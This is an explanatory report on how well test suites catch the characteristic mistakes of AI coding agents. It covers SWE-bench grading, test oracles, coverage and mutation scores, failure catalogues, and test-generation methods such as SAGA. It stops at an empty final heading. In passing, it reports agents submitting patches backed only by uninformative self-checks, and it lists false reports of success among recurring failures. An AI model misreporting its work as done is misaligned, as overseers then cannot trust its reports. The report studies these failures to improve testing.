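# Testing AI coding agents: how well test suites catch the mistakes these agents typically make

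## How coding agents are tested and what a passing test shows

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, edits files in it, runs commands and tests, and submits a result with little human help. Researchers and companies mostly judge these agents by running tests on the code the agents submit. A test runs a program on a given input and compares the output with the correct one. Programmers have long used tests to check their own and their colleagues' work, but whether the same tests catch a language model's mistakes depends on where the tests came from and what they compare.

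### A task and its grade

*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a date-formatting routine that mishandles locales, the regional conventions for writing dates. The agent gets the bug report and a copy of the repository. It searches for the routine, opens files, changes some lines, runs a test, reads the output and changes the lines again. A typical successful run takes dozens of such steps.

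The model only produces text. A program around it, the scaffold (many papers say "agent harness"), turns the text into commands, returns the output to the model and repeats this until the model submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code base. Scaffolds differ a good deal and affect the score, so a score describes a model and a scaffold together. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, note that a custom scaffold raised the score of the model Claude 3.7 from 62.3% to 70.2%.

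An agent's submission is weak evidence that it solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 trials, each a single attempt by one agent at one task, in which four models worked on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its trials but solved the task in 44% of them, according to an outside check.

The best-known outside check is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a developer's proposed change to a repository, often made in response to an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The team selected pull requests that the projects had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

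Each pull request supplies two things that the agent never sees: the developer's code, or reference patch ("gold patch" in many papers), and the developer's new or changed tests. The agent sees the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. Tests that an agent can neither see nor run while it works are held-out tests. When the agent has finished, the test harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results, goes through these steps:

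1. It restores the original snapshot of the repository, in an environment with the right versions of everything the project depends on.
2. It adds the developer's tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch. A patch that will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to mend its format, scores zero.
4. It runs the test files that the developer's change touched.
5. It looks up the results in two lists. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the reference patch and passed after it. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both times.

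The agent has resolved the task if every test on both lists passes. A missing result counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit.

The fail-to-pass tests check whether a patch fixes the problem in the issue, and the pass-to-pass tests are meant to check that it breaks nothing else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so in a typical task, whether the reported problem counts as fixed depends on one test. Brand and Denain point out that the pass-to-pass tests come only from the files that the developer's own test changes touched, so a patch that breaks a distant part of the repository can still pass all of the task's tests.

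### What decides that an output is correct

Every test needs an oracle, the testers' term for whatever determines the correct output. It can be an assertion, a reference program, a stated requirement or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "test oracle problem" as the difficulty of telling, for a given input, the desired behaviour from behaviour that may be incorrect. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 the function correctly returns false, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The oracle has to get this rule from somewhere. Anyone can look it up, but for most programs nobody has written down the right answers in advance.

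Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending a test's verdict. In SWE-bench, this would be the judgement of the developer who wrote the test to go with a particular fix, if it is a fail-to-pass test, and the existing code for most pass-to-pass tests. Tests based on existing code catch later changes in behaviour, but they also preserve any bug built into the old tests' expected results.

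*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes two kinds of oracle error, the miss and the false alarm. For patches, a miss is a **false acceptance**, in which the tests pass a wrong solution, and a false alarm is a **false rejection**, in which they fail a correct one. A common cause of false rejection is a test that checks an incidental detail of the reference patch. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for finding and fixing bugs, describes a test that requires the exact wording of an error message that the project never promised. To avoid a similar problem, Jimenez and colleagues dropped tasks whose tests call a function that first appears in the reference patch, since no one could guess its name. Engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators had already screened, still found tests tied to one implementation.

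Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, observe that when the set of patches is fixed and the tests give the same result on every run, adding a test either shrinks the set of accepted patches or leaves it unchanged. Added tests therefore never increase false acceptances and never reduce false rejections. Whether fewer false acceptances are worth the risk of more false rejections depends on the new tests' oracles.

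### Passing the suite and meeting the requirement

A requirement applies to every input the program may receive, but a test suite contains only some of those inputs. Research on automated program repair, which predates language-model agents, therefore calls a patch "plausible" if it passes the given suite and "correct" only if it does what the requirement demands. Judging correctness by comparing a patch's text with the developer's code is also unreliable. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed syntactically from the developer's version.

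One way to estimate how many patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests are incorrect is to write new tests designed to break them. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an adversarial auditor to do this for every passing patch, counting a new test only if the agent's patch failed it and the reference patch passed it. The auditor found such a test for 26.8% of the passing patches. This is good evidence that the original suites leave a lot untested, but weaker evidence of how many patches are wrong. Where the issue leaves some behaviour open, a patch can differ from the reference and still be correct, and the auditor can also miss real faults.

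### Running a line and checking it

Measuring coverage is a way to estimate a test suite's quality with less work than testing it against real wrong patches. **Line coverage** is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. **Branch coverage** is the share of possible jumps at decision points that the tests take. *Branch coverage measurement*, a page in Coverage.py's documentation, shows the difference with a function that sets a variable `y` only if its argument is true, and then returns `y`. Calling the function once with the argument 1 runs every line, but branch coverage shows that the condition was never false. If it were false, the function would crash because `y` would have no value.

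Both measures record what ran. Neither records whether an assertion would have noticed a wrong result, and neither can register an input that nobody tried. A function of two lines is enough to see this. It should return the last *n* items of a list:

```python
def last_n(xs, n):
    return xs[-n:]
```

The function `last_n(xs, n)` uses the slice `xs[-n:]` to return the last *n* items of a list. In Python a negative index counts from the end, so `xs[-2:]` begins two items before the end. A test that calls `last_n([10, 20, 30, 40], 2)` and expects `[30, 40]` passes with 100% line coverage. Branch coverage adds nothing because the function has no branches. When *n* is 0, the function should return an empty list, but according to Python's documentation "-0 is still 0", so the slice begins at the start and the function returns all four items. The test runs the faulty line but cannot detect the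 fault, because the slice is correct when *n* is 2.

If the programmer had thought of this and added a line that returns an empty list when *n* is 0, the same test would not have run that line, and the coverage report would have shown the gap. Coverage can reveal an untested case only if someone has written code for it, so it can't reveal a case the programmer forgot.

**Mutation score** is a stricter measure. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on them. Each copy is a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if they pass on the original and fail on the copy. The score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original on every input. Here are four alterations of the return line in `last_n`, with *n* = 2 throughout:

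| Returned value | List of four: expected `[30, 40]` | List of five: expected `[40, 50]` |
|---|---|---|
| `xs[n:]` | `[30, 40]`, survives | `[30, 40, 50]`, killed |
| `xs[:-n]` | `[10, 20]`, killed | `[10, 20, 30]`, killed |
| `xs[-n-1:]` | `[20, 30, 40]`, killed | `[30, 40, 50]`, killed |
| `[]` | `[]`, killed | `[]`, killed |

The mutation score is 75% with the four-item list, because removing the minus sign makes no difference when *n* is half the list's length. Adding a fifth item raises the score to 100%. Coverage was 100% both times, so mutation testing revealed a weakness in the first test that coverage did not show. But the fault at *n* = 0 remains undetected, because the mutants are all variations on a line that was already wrong. If the tool had started from a correct version, such as `xs[max(len(xs) - n, 0):]`, then `xs[-n:]` would have been a possible mutant and would have survived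 both tests. However, the usual small edits, such as swapping an operator or changing a constant, would hardly ever produce it.

Larger studies support the same ranking of coverage and mutation score, and show the limits of both. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports test suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of 4%. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used 11 language models to generate 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods that had contained real bugs. When the models worked from the repaired code, coverage partly indicated which model wrote stronger suites, but among suites from the same model, its correlation with bugs found was typically below 0.2. When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage did not reliably indicate how strong a suite was. Mutation analysis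 could not be used in that case, because it requires tests that pass on the existing code, and a test that exposes the bug fails on that code.

The inputs that tests miss are often edge cases such as *n* = 0. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), Shi, Luo and colleagues examined 14,320 tests that four language models wrote for complex Java functions. Among the tests that ran, average coverage was above 93% for boolean arguments, but 38.8% for empty arguments, 34.8% for null ones and 23.8% for negative numbers.

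### Tests for one developer's fix

The `last_n` bug could easily be a SWE-bench task. A user reports that *n* = 0 returns the whole list. The developer adds a line that returns an empty list when *n* is 0, and also adds a test for that case, which becomes the fail-to-pass test. The old test with *n* = 2 becomes the pass-to-pass test. An agent instead changes the return value to `xs[len(xs) - n:]`, and both tests pass. But for a four-item list and *n* = 5, the slice now starts at -1, so the function returns only `[40]`. The old code returned all four items. The developer had no reason to test *n* = 5, because their fix could not have broken it.

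Most of the test suites that now grade coding agents were written to confirm one fix, not to catch what a model might do instead. This gap matters more if models make certain kinds of mistake again and again across tasks (characteristic failures) than if their mistakes are random. A suite can then miss the same kind every time, but a tester who knows the kinds can write tests for them. Measures such as the detection rate, the share of known wrong solutions that a suite rejects, can help show how well existing tests catch characteristic failures and how much better tests designed around them would do.

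Some evidence suggests that a test suite can accept the reference patch and still misclassify other patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates suites against pools of correct and incorrect patches for the same issue, over 619 tasks. According to figures quoted by Wu and colleagues, the best configuration wrote tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference patch in 59.29% of tasks, but classified every sampled patch correctly in only 9.21%. The second standard is severe, since one wrong verdict fails the whole task, and models wrote the tests. Even so, the drop is far too large for success on the reference patch to guarantee correct verdicts on other patches.

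Developers also use tests of this kind to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards patches that pass and makes similar patches more likely. Agents run tests as they work to check whether they are done. The same gap in a test suite can therefore inflate a benchmark score, reward a wrong solution in training and lead an agent to stop too early.

Xu and Wu measured how often agents rely on uninformative tests when checking their own patches. In their date-formatting example, the agent writes a test that checks only whether the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the repair. Xu and Wu recorded the checks that one model, gpt-5.6-sol, ran after its first edit in 643 trials on 110 tasks, then replayed each check on the original buggy code and on the reference patch. Of the 2,548 passing results they could compare, 46.0% gave no information about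 whether the bug was gone. In 23.8% of the trials without added prompts about the model's evidence, it submitted a patch when its only passing results were uninformative ones.

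## Which mistakes recur: studies of failed code and failed runs

Designing tests around characteristic failures makes sense only if models repeat their mistakes. Researchers have looked for repetition mainly by collecting failed programs or runs, sorting them by cause, and counting each type. The proportions they report differ a good deal, partly because some sorted by error message, some by the step at which the agent went wrong, and some by the fault in the final patch.

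### Errors in generated code

The largest catalogue, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), contains 86,726 programming-contest solutions that would not compile or that crashed. Seven models wrote them in C++, Java, C and Rust. Two experts labelled 600 of the solutions by hand. A language model then labelled the whole collection, and its labels exactly matched the experts' for 81% to 91% of the hand-labelled sample, depending on the programming language and the type of error.

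About 60% of the solutions failed to compile. Missing imports made up 56.6% of these errors in C++, and mismatched types made up about 43% in Java and Rust. Such errors matter little for test design, because an agent that can run a compiler sees them before it submits.

The 34,057 crashes are more useful to a tester. The most common cause in C++ (60% of crashes), C (51%) and Java (46%) was accessing an array or similar structure outside its bounds. In one Java example, a loop reads the item two places before the current one without checking that it exists. In Rust, the most common cause was numeric overflow, where a result is too large for its data type. It caused 44% of crashes in Rust, compared with 4% to 5% in the other languages. The models probably make this mistake in all four languages, but Rust's debug builds stop the program when a number overflows, while programs in the other languages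 usually continue with a wrong value.

Missing input checks show the same effect. Wrong assumptions about the input format caused 26% of crashes in Java and 22% in Rust, but only 4% in C++ and 1% in C, where the usual input functions skip blank lines. A C or C++ program may instead produce a wrong answer, and the catalogue leaves out wrong answers and timeouts. It therefore covers the faults that are easiest to test for, since detecting a crash requires almost no knowledge of the correct output.

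### Where agents go wrong

Agents can compile and run their code, so their failures look different. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models in three scaffolds on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Of 1,794 complete trials, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each trial, and two people checked them against the log and decided the final labels. They also marked the decisive error, the step that in hindsight determined the failure.

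The decisive error was a false premise, meaning an unverified assumption about the task or the environment, in 30.7% of failed trials. Missing knowledge accounted for 24.0%, and ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement for 14.9%. The study classed 57.9% of decisive errors as "epistemic", meaning the agent ignored, forgot or misread information that was available to it.

The decisive errors came early, at a median of step 7 in trials with a median length of 27 steps, but the first visible sign appeared around step 16. In one trial, a command to enter the repository's directory failed without a message. The agent built a website in the wrong directory, and 21 steps later Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

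The team also gave a separate model the log up to a given step and asked whether the trial was already beyond recovery. The model identified 18.2% of unrecoverable trials when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. For trials with a neglected requirement, adding the core requirements raised the figure from 3% to 22%. An agent that has forgotten a requirement appears to be working normally to anyone who doesn't know the requirement, so a test for this mistake has to come from the task description.

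Tests check the program an agent produces, not the false premises behind its errors. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, traced how such premises lead to faulty programs. They recorded 400 trials by four open-weight models on 100 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A language model extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the agents' written reasoning, and an agent with the original repository looked for evidence against each claim and refuted 11.2% of them. People confirmed 86.3% of a sample of these refutations, so at least 9.6% of the claims were probably wrong.

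The agents made faulty claims less often about the task than about the code. Of their claims about the requirements, 5.5% were faulty, compared with 13.5% of those about existing code and 14.7% of those about how a fix would work. The confirmed errors were more often about how a real function or file behaved, and few involved invented ones. For example, one agent added a validation method to a configuration class and assumed the program would call it, but the program validated only the top-level sections, so the method never ran.

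Faulty claims in an agent's reasoning are a poor predictor of failure, since 96.7% of the successful trials had at least one. The team therefore worked backwards from the 188 failed patches. They wrote a repair for each, then searched the reasoning for a false claim behind the defect, and found one in 127 cases. When they replayed these trials up to the point of submission and corrected one claim, the agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of 182 replays. But the correction also shows the agent where to look, so the result is better evidence that agents can repair such defects when told about them than that the false claims caused them.

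One of these defects appeared in a task for the forum software NodeBB, which was to reserve certain tags for privileged users. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether the match should be case-sensitive and settled on "Probably exact". NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before saving it, so an ordinary user can create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`.

Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, sorted failures by how the trial ended. They ran three small open-weight models in six scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 1,100 of the 1,800 trials failed. The agent got stuck or ran out of budget in 35.1% of the failed trials, and submitted a wrong or incomplete fix in 32.9%. It did not check its work enough in 12.8%, and edited none of the files in the reference patch in 11.7%. Its tools or communication broke down in the other 7.5%.

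These shares are uncertain, partly because the two Claude models that labelled the trials agreed on only 784 of them. One of the models settled the rest in a further pass. Each trial was also given the first label that fitted from a fixed list. "Wrong or incomplete fix" was last on that list, so it covers only trials that no earlier label fitted. For test design, the clearest result is that about 43% of the failures were loops, exhausted budgets or breakdowns. These usually leave no finished patch, and any test suite would reject them.

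Other catalogues give quite different numbers. In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), the patch did not make the fail-to-pass tests pass in 91.3% of 126 unresolved tasks, and it broke a pass-to-pass test in only 4.8%. *BC-Bench* (2026), which uses a programming language for business software, attributes 47.7% of failures to edits in the wrong file or the wrong part of a file, and 5.7% to code that would not build. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), build, type and runtime failures account for 26.2% of 263 failures. In another 21.7%, the agent wrote code but did not connect it to the part of the program that the user reaches. The tasks and labels differ too much for an average of these shares to be meaningful.

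*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 trials by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. On 55 of the 500 tasks, no agent succeeded, though 12 of these required changing at most ten lines in a single file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases, but in ten it misjudged where in the program's design the fix belonged or how broad it should be.

One of these tasks involves Matplotlib, a plotting library that doubles a figure's resolution internally on some screens. Saving the figure stored the doubled value, so every reload doubled it again. The reference patch saves the original value. The agent instead edited four display files to try to prevent the doubling. Mehtiyev and Assunção read only the best agents' trials on these tasks, so weaker agents may have failed for other reasons. Some of the 12 tasks may also have tests that only the reference approach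 can pass, a defect engineers have found elsewhere in this benchmark.

### Learning the patterns automatically

Sorting failures by hand is slow, and someone has to repeat it for each new model. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, automated the work with a method called PALLA:

1. The model under study produces many outputs of one type, such as TypeScript functions.
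2. A compiler or other checker separates valid outputs from invalid ones and, where it can, groups the invalid ones by error.
3. Another language model reads each group and writes short Python functions, or filters, that recognise the mistake.
4. PALLA tries each filter on the collected outputs. If a filter catches no errors or rejects valid outputs, the other model gets a few chances to revise it, and PALLA then discards it if it still fails.

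The filters can then stop the model in the middle of an output and make it try again.

When the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, its errors were heavily clustered. One filter, for three nonexistent operations, caught 35.0% of them. The three most active filters caught 51.7%, and all 20 together caught 74.2%.

However, blocking one type of mistake can make another more common. Before filtering, 260 of 500 TypeScript samples from the smallest model had a particular syntax error. The first round of filters cut this to 7, but errors of another type rose from 23 to 51. PALLA also needs many failures to learn from. Gemma3-12B wrote TypeScript that compiled 95% of the time, and PALLA's filters for it caught only 4.0% of the remaining errors. For code, PALLA used only a compiler as its oracle, so it could not learn from programs that compile but do the wrong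 thing, which are the failures that matter most with capable agents.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Whether different models make the same mistakes depends on how narrowly one defines a mistake. In MLIR, a model's own filters caught 69.4% of its errors on average, but filters from other models caught only 24.4%. In TypeScript, the figures were 68.6% and 65.3%, but the gap was small partly because some filters also rejected other models' valid code. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, missing imports made up 93.2% of one model's C++ compilation errors, while another model made this mistake once. But out-of-bounds access caused between 39% and 50% of Java crashes for each of the seven models.

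In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) checked whether solutions to the same problem fail the same tests, using 12 models, five languages and 224 contest problems of moderate difficulty. If two solutions fail *a* and *b* of *T* tests independently, they should share *ab/T* failures on average. For example, if one fails 5 of 20 tests and the other fails 4, they should share one failure on average. Sharing all four would be 3.8 standard deviations above that average.

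The actual average was 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases. The excess was statistically significant for 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on edge cases. Some of this overlap may reflect the difficulty of the inputs, since two unrelated mistakes can both cause a failure on the largest permitted input. Analyzing edge cases separately only partly reduces this problem. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but repeated solutions from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

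In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found and explained a mistake shared by agent-written programs. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, agents wrote 69 versions in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of them passed 200 random acceptance tests. When these 48 were run on a million more random inputs, two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

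Most of the faulty versions went wrong when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1), the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 can contain them. If the permitted radius is 2.2, the faulty method rejects the points even though they fit.

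This mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. In each language, at least two versions failed together on 419 of the million inputs. At that rate, 200 random tests have about an 8% chance of including at least one such input. A tester who knew about the mistake could expose it with the three points above.

The human programmers in 1986 also had trouble with the geometry, so the task itself probably causes some of these errors. Training data may contribute too. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that models' bugs often resemble common human ones, because models learn from human code. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), models reproduced buggy versions of code more often than the corrected versions, especially when the training data contained only the buggy version. Test design for agents can therefore reasonably start from the mistakes humans are known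 to make.

### Do the mistakes persist in newer models?

There is less evidence on how mistakes differ between models. The survey reports that newer versions of a model usually produce fewer bugs, and that the types of bug vary with the model and its size. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code made fewer errors than the general version, but the types of error occurred in similar proportions.

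Wang and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of two families. The newer DeepSeek model solved 64 of the 100 tasks, up from 43, and the newer Qwen model solved 61, up from 44. The share of faulty claims fell from 13.3% to 10.1% for DeepSeek but rose from 9.8% to 12.0% for Qwen. Most of the rise came from the newer Qwen model reasoning more about existing code, where errors are common. The general pattern of mistakes changed little between the older and newer models. In all four, claims about requirements were the most reliable, and the most common error was misstating how real code behaves or what it must do.

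The scaffold also affects which failures appear. In *Pairing Matters*, loops and exhausted budgets made up 95% of one model's failures in the SWE-agent scaffold, but 32% in OpenHands. The scaffold may matter less for stronger models. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that two agents using the same strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, in different scaffolds had the same result on 93% of tasks. Given their success rates, they would have agreed on about 67% if their results had been independent. Agents with the same scaffold but different models agreed on 47% to 88% of tasks. However, two agents that fail the same task may have made different mistakes.

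Together, the studies support designing tests around broad kinds of mistake, such as missed boundaries or false assumptions about existing code. In *Failure as a Process*, epistemic errors were the largest category in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold. Specific errors, such as a nonexistent function that one model often calls, are much less likely to recur in another model, and tests for them may soon become outdated.

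### From mistakes to tests

A functional test can expose a mistake only if the mistake changes the program's behaviour on some input. The researchers mostly did not run tests for the mistakes they described, so the last column of this table is inferred from their descriptions. "None" marks mistakes that no functional test exposes.

| Recurring mistake | Source | Test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
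| Access out of bounds | *Unreliable in Practice?* | Empty, single-item and largest permitted inputs |
| Numeric overflow | *Unreliable in Practice?* | Very large values, with an exact result as the oracle |
| Wrong assumption about input format | *Unreliable in Practice?* | Blank lines, extra spaces and malformed values |
| Method that works for most inputs | Ron and colleagues | An input on which the correct and the tempting method differ |
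| Forgotten requirement | *Failure as a Process* | A test for each requirement in the task description |
| Requirement applied too narrowly | Wang and colleagues | Variants of an input, such as `locked` and `LOCKED` |
| New code that the program never reaches | *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* | A test through the entry point that users reach |
| Symptom treated instead of cause | Mehtiyev and Assunção | Another route to the same fault, such as saving and reloading |
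| Existing behaviour broken | *Kozuchi Agent* | Existing tests from the whole repository |
| Loop or exhausted budget | *Pairing Matters* | None: tests reject an unfinished patch, but only the log shows why |
| Too little checking by the agent | *Pairing Matters* | None: a test judges the patch, not the work behind it |
| False claim that does not affect the patch | Wang and colleagues | None: the program behaves correctly |
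| False report of success | *Failure as a Process* | None: tests can show that the task is unsolved, but someone must compare the report with the log |

### The mistakes that passed

Most of these catalogues start with code or trials that a test suite or compiler rejected. If the tests missed a mistake, the trial counted as a success and never entered the catalogue. For example, if agents make 100 boundary mistakes and 100 mistakes with user permissions, and the tests catch 90 of the boundary mistakes but only 10 of the permission mistakes, boundary mistakes will make up 90% of the catalogue even though both kinds are equally common. A team that uses the catalogue to decide which tests to write will mostly add tests for the kinds of mistakes its suite already catches well.

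The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of Wang and colleagues' 182 replays, but its patch passed more tests in only 34. Sometimes another defect remained, and sometimes, as with the reserved tags in NodeBB, no test covered the corrected behaviour. The team also found faulty patches among the successful trials. One patch added a function for older browsers in a way that makes the function appear as an extra item in certain loops over a list. These single examples do not give a rate, but *SWE-Proof*'s adversarial tests of passing patches suggest that such cases are not rare.

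Ron and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting with programs that had passed. Of the 48 versions that passed all 200 acceptance tests, 21 failed on at least one of the million further inputs. The team could check so many inputs because it had a reference program that gave the correct answer for each one. Few repositories have such a program, so finding the kinds of mistake that existing tests miss usually means writing new tests for passing patches or having engineers read the patches.

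## Measuring how many kinds of failure a test suite catches

Although testers can use the change in a suite's detection rate (the share of known wrong programs it rejects) to measure how much new tests for a missed mistake help, the rate can be high even when the suite misses many kinds of mistake. This is because some mistakes usually appear far more often than others in collections of wrong programs. If 90 out of 100 programs share one mistake, a suite that catches only that mistake rejects 90% of them. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures that partly correct for this, using programming-contest problems, which come with correct solutions and many failed submissions.

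### Four measures and a small case

- **Detection rate**, as before, is the share of known wrong programs that the suite rejects.
- **Verifier accuracy** is the share of problems for which the suite rejects every known wrong program.
- **Distinct error pattern coverage** is the number of different patterns among the tests, where a test's pattern is the set of wrong programs it catches. Tests that catch nothing do not count.
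- **Diversity ratio** is the number of distinct patterns divided by the number of tests.

Suppose a problem has four known wrong programs and a suite of three tests:

| | Program A | Program B | Program C | Program D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| Test 2 | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| Test 3 | missed | missed | caught | missed |

The detection rate is 3/4. Verifier accuracy for this problem is 0, because D gets through. Tests 1 and 2 have the same pattern, so the suite has two distinct patterns and a diversity ratio of 2/3. Deleting test 2 would raise the ratio to 1 without catching anything more, so the ratio measures economy more than strength. (The paper's formula lists the problems on which a test reveals an error, where this example lists wrong programs, so its published ratios may not match this calculation exactly.)

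Verifier accuracy depends heavily on the number of wrong programs in the collection. The suite might miss any program that is added, so the score can only stay the same or fall as the collection grows. Two verifier accuracies are comparable only if they come from the same collection.

### Why more tests of the same sort stop helping

An easy way to get many tests is to have a model write a program that generates random inputs, then run a correct solution on them to get the expected outputs. Ma and colleagues found that the detection rate of such suites levels off below 100% as tests are added, and derived a formula to explain this.

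Let *p* be the average chance that one test catches a wrong program. If tests caught programs independently, *n* tests would all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1, 50 tests would catch 99.5% of wrong programs. But tests from one generator tend to catch the same programs. If *r* is the average correlation between two tests' results, the variance of the number of tests that catch a program is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent tests. Survey statisticians divide a sample's size by this factor to find how many independent observations it is worth:

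effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Replacing *n* with the effective number of tests gives a detection rate of about 1 − (1 − *p*)^(effective number). As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so the detection rate approaches 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*r*). With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05, 50 tests are equivalent to about 14.5 independent ones and catch about 78% of wrong programs. Adding more tests can raise the effective number to at most 20 and the detection rate to at most about 88%.

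The weak step is the replacement. The effective number comes from the variance of a mean, and it correctly describes how precise an average of correlated results is. The chance that every test misses is a different quantity, and *p* and *r* do not determine it. Both collections of wrong programs in the table below have *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05, but neither behaves as the formula predicts:

| Wrong programs | Caught by 50 tests | Caught by unlimited tests |
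|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the formula | 78% | 88% |
| 31% never fail a generated test; the others fail 14.5% of tests | 69% | 69% |
| Half fail 16.7% of tests; half fail 3.3% | 91% | 100% |

A simpler explanation for a ceiling below 100% is that the generator never produces the inputs that trigger some faults. If a generator draws its inputs independently and a wrong program fails on a share *q* of them, *n* tests all miss the program with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. This falls to zero as *n* grows unless *q* is zero, so a true ceiling means that *q* is zero for some wrong programs. For example, a generator that draws only small graphs will never expose a program that fails only on large ones. Very rare triggers have nearly the same effect in practice, since 100 tests have only about a 1% chance of catching a program that fails on one input in 10,000.

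The measured curves flatten as the formula predicts, but they would also flatten if inputs of this kind could not trigger some faults. Either way, adding inputs from a different source helps more than adding inputs from the same one. Ma and colleagues found this when they mixed random tests from two models. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, verifier accuracy averaged over suites of up to 50 tests was 0.20 for one model, 0.17 for the other, and 0.26 for the mixture.

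### Writing tests from other people's mistakes

TCGBench, a dataset by Ma and colleagues, contains 1,840 problems from three contest sites, with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions per problem. The main experiments used three open-weight models released between September 2024 and March 2025: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-V3-0324. When these models wrote complete tests, including the expected outputs, most tests were invalid. The valid ones often caught fewer than 60% of wrong submissions.

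The team's own method, SAGA, gives the model human solutions to learn from:

1. The model reads ten correct solutions to a problem and notes the limits, boundary values and special cases that their authors handled.
2. It compares a user's failed submission with the same user's corrected version and looks for inputs on which the two differ.
3. It writes scripts that generate such inputs, and code that checks whether the inputs obey the problem's rules.
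4. A known correct program runs on the inputs and supplies the expected outputs.

The main comparison used 270 recent problems, with about 41 wrong submissions each and up to 50 tests per problem. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote the tests:

| Method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes complete tests (TestChain) | 68.3% | 11.9% | 50.1% |
| Mutated inputs (EvalPlus) | 71.1% | 15.2% | 79.3% |
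| Random inputs | 81.1% | 16.7% | 79.4% |
| SAGA, correct solutions only | 88.0% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
| SAGA, failed submissions only | 88.2% | 26.7% | 94.4% |
| SAGA, both | 90.6% | 32.6% | 94.1% |
| SAGA with a simpler prompt | 84.5% | 19.1% | 96.2% |

SAGA's advantage is much larger in verifier accuracy than in detection rate, but it still let at least one wrong submission through on two thirds of the problems. If SAGA had an independent 90.6% chance of catching each wrong submission, it would catch all 41 on fewer than 2% of problems. It actually did so on 32.6%, so the misses are concentrated in certain problems, which helps in deciding where to add tests. The diversity ratio is a poor guide to quality here, because the version with the simpler prompt has the highest ratio but much lower verifier accuracy than full SAGA.

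Some of SAGA's lead may come from studying the same mistakes it is scored on, because the paper lists the 41 wrong submissions per problem as material for writing the tests. This can't explain all of the lead, because the version that used only correct solutions also did far better than random inputs. Failed submissions do seem to add something that correct solutions don't, since removing them and doubling the number of correct solutions lowered verifier accuracy on Codeforces problems from 47.1% to 38.7%.

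On 101 problems shared with LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, SAGA's stronger tests also lowered models' average success rate by 9.6% in relative terms, and two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking. Using SAGA on a software repository would be harder, because a typical issue has one reference patch and no archive of failed attempts by people. Failed patches from earlier agents could partly substitute for those attempts.

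### Counting error patterns instead of wrong programs

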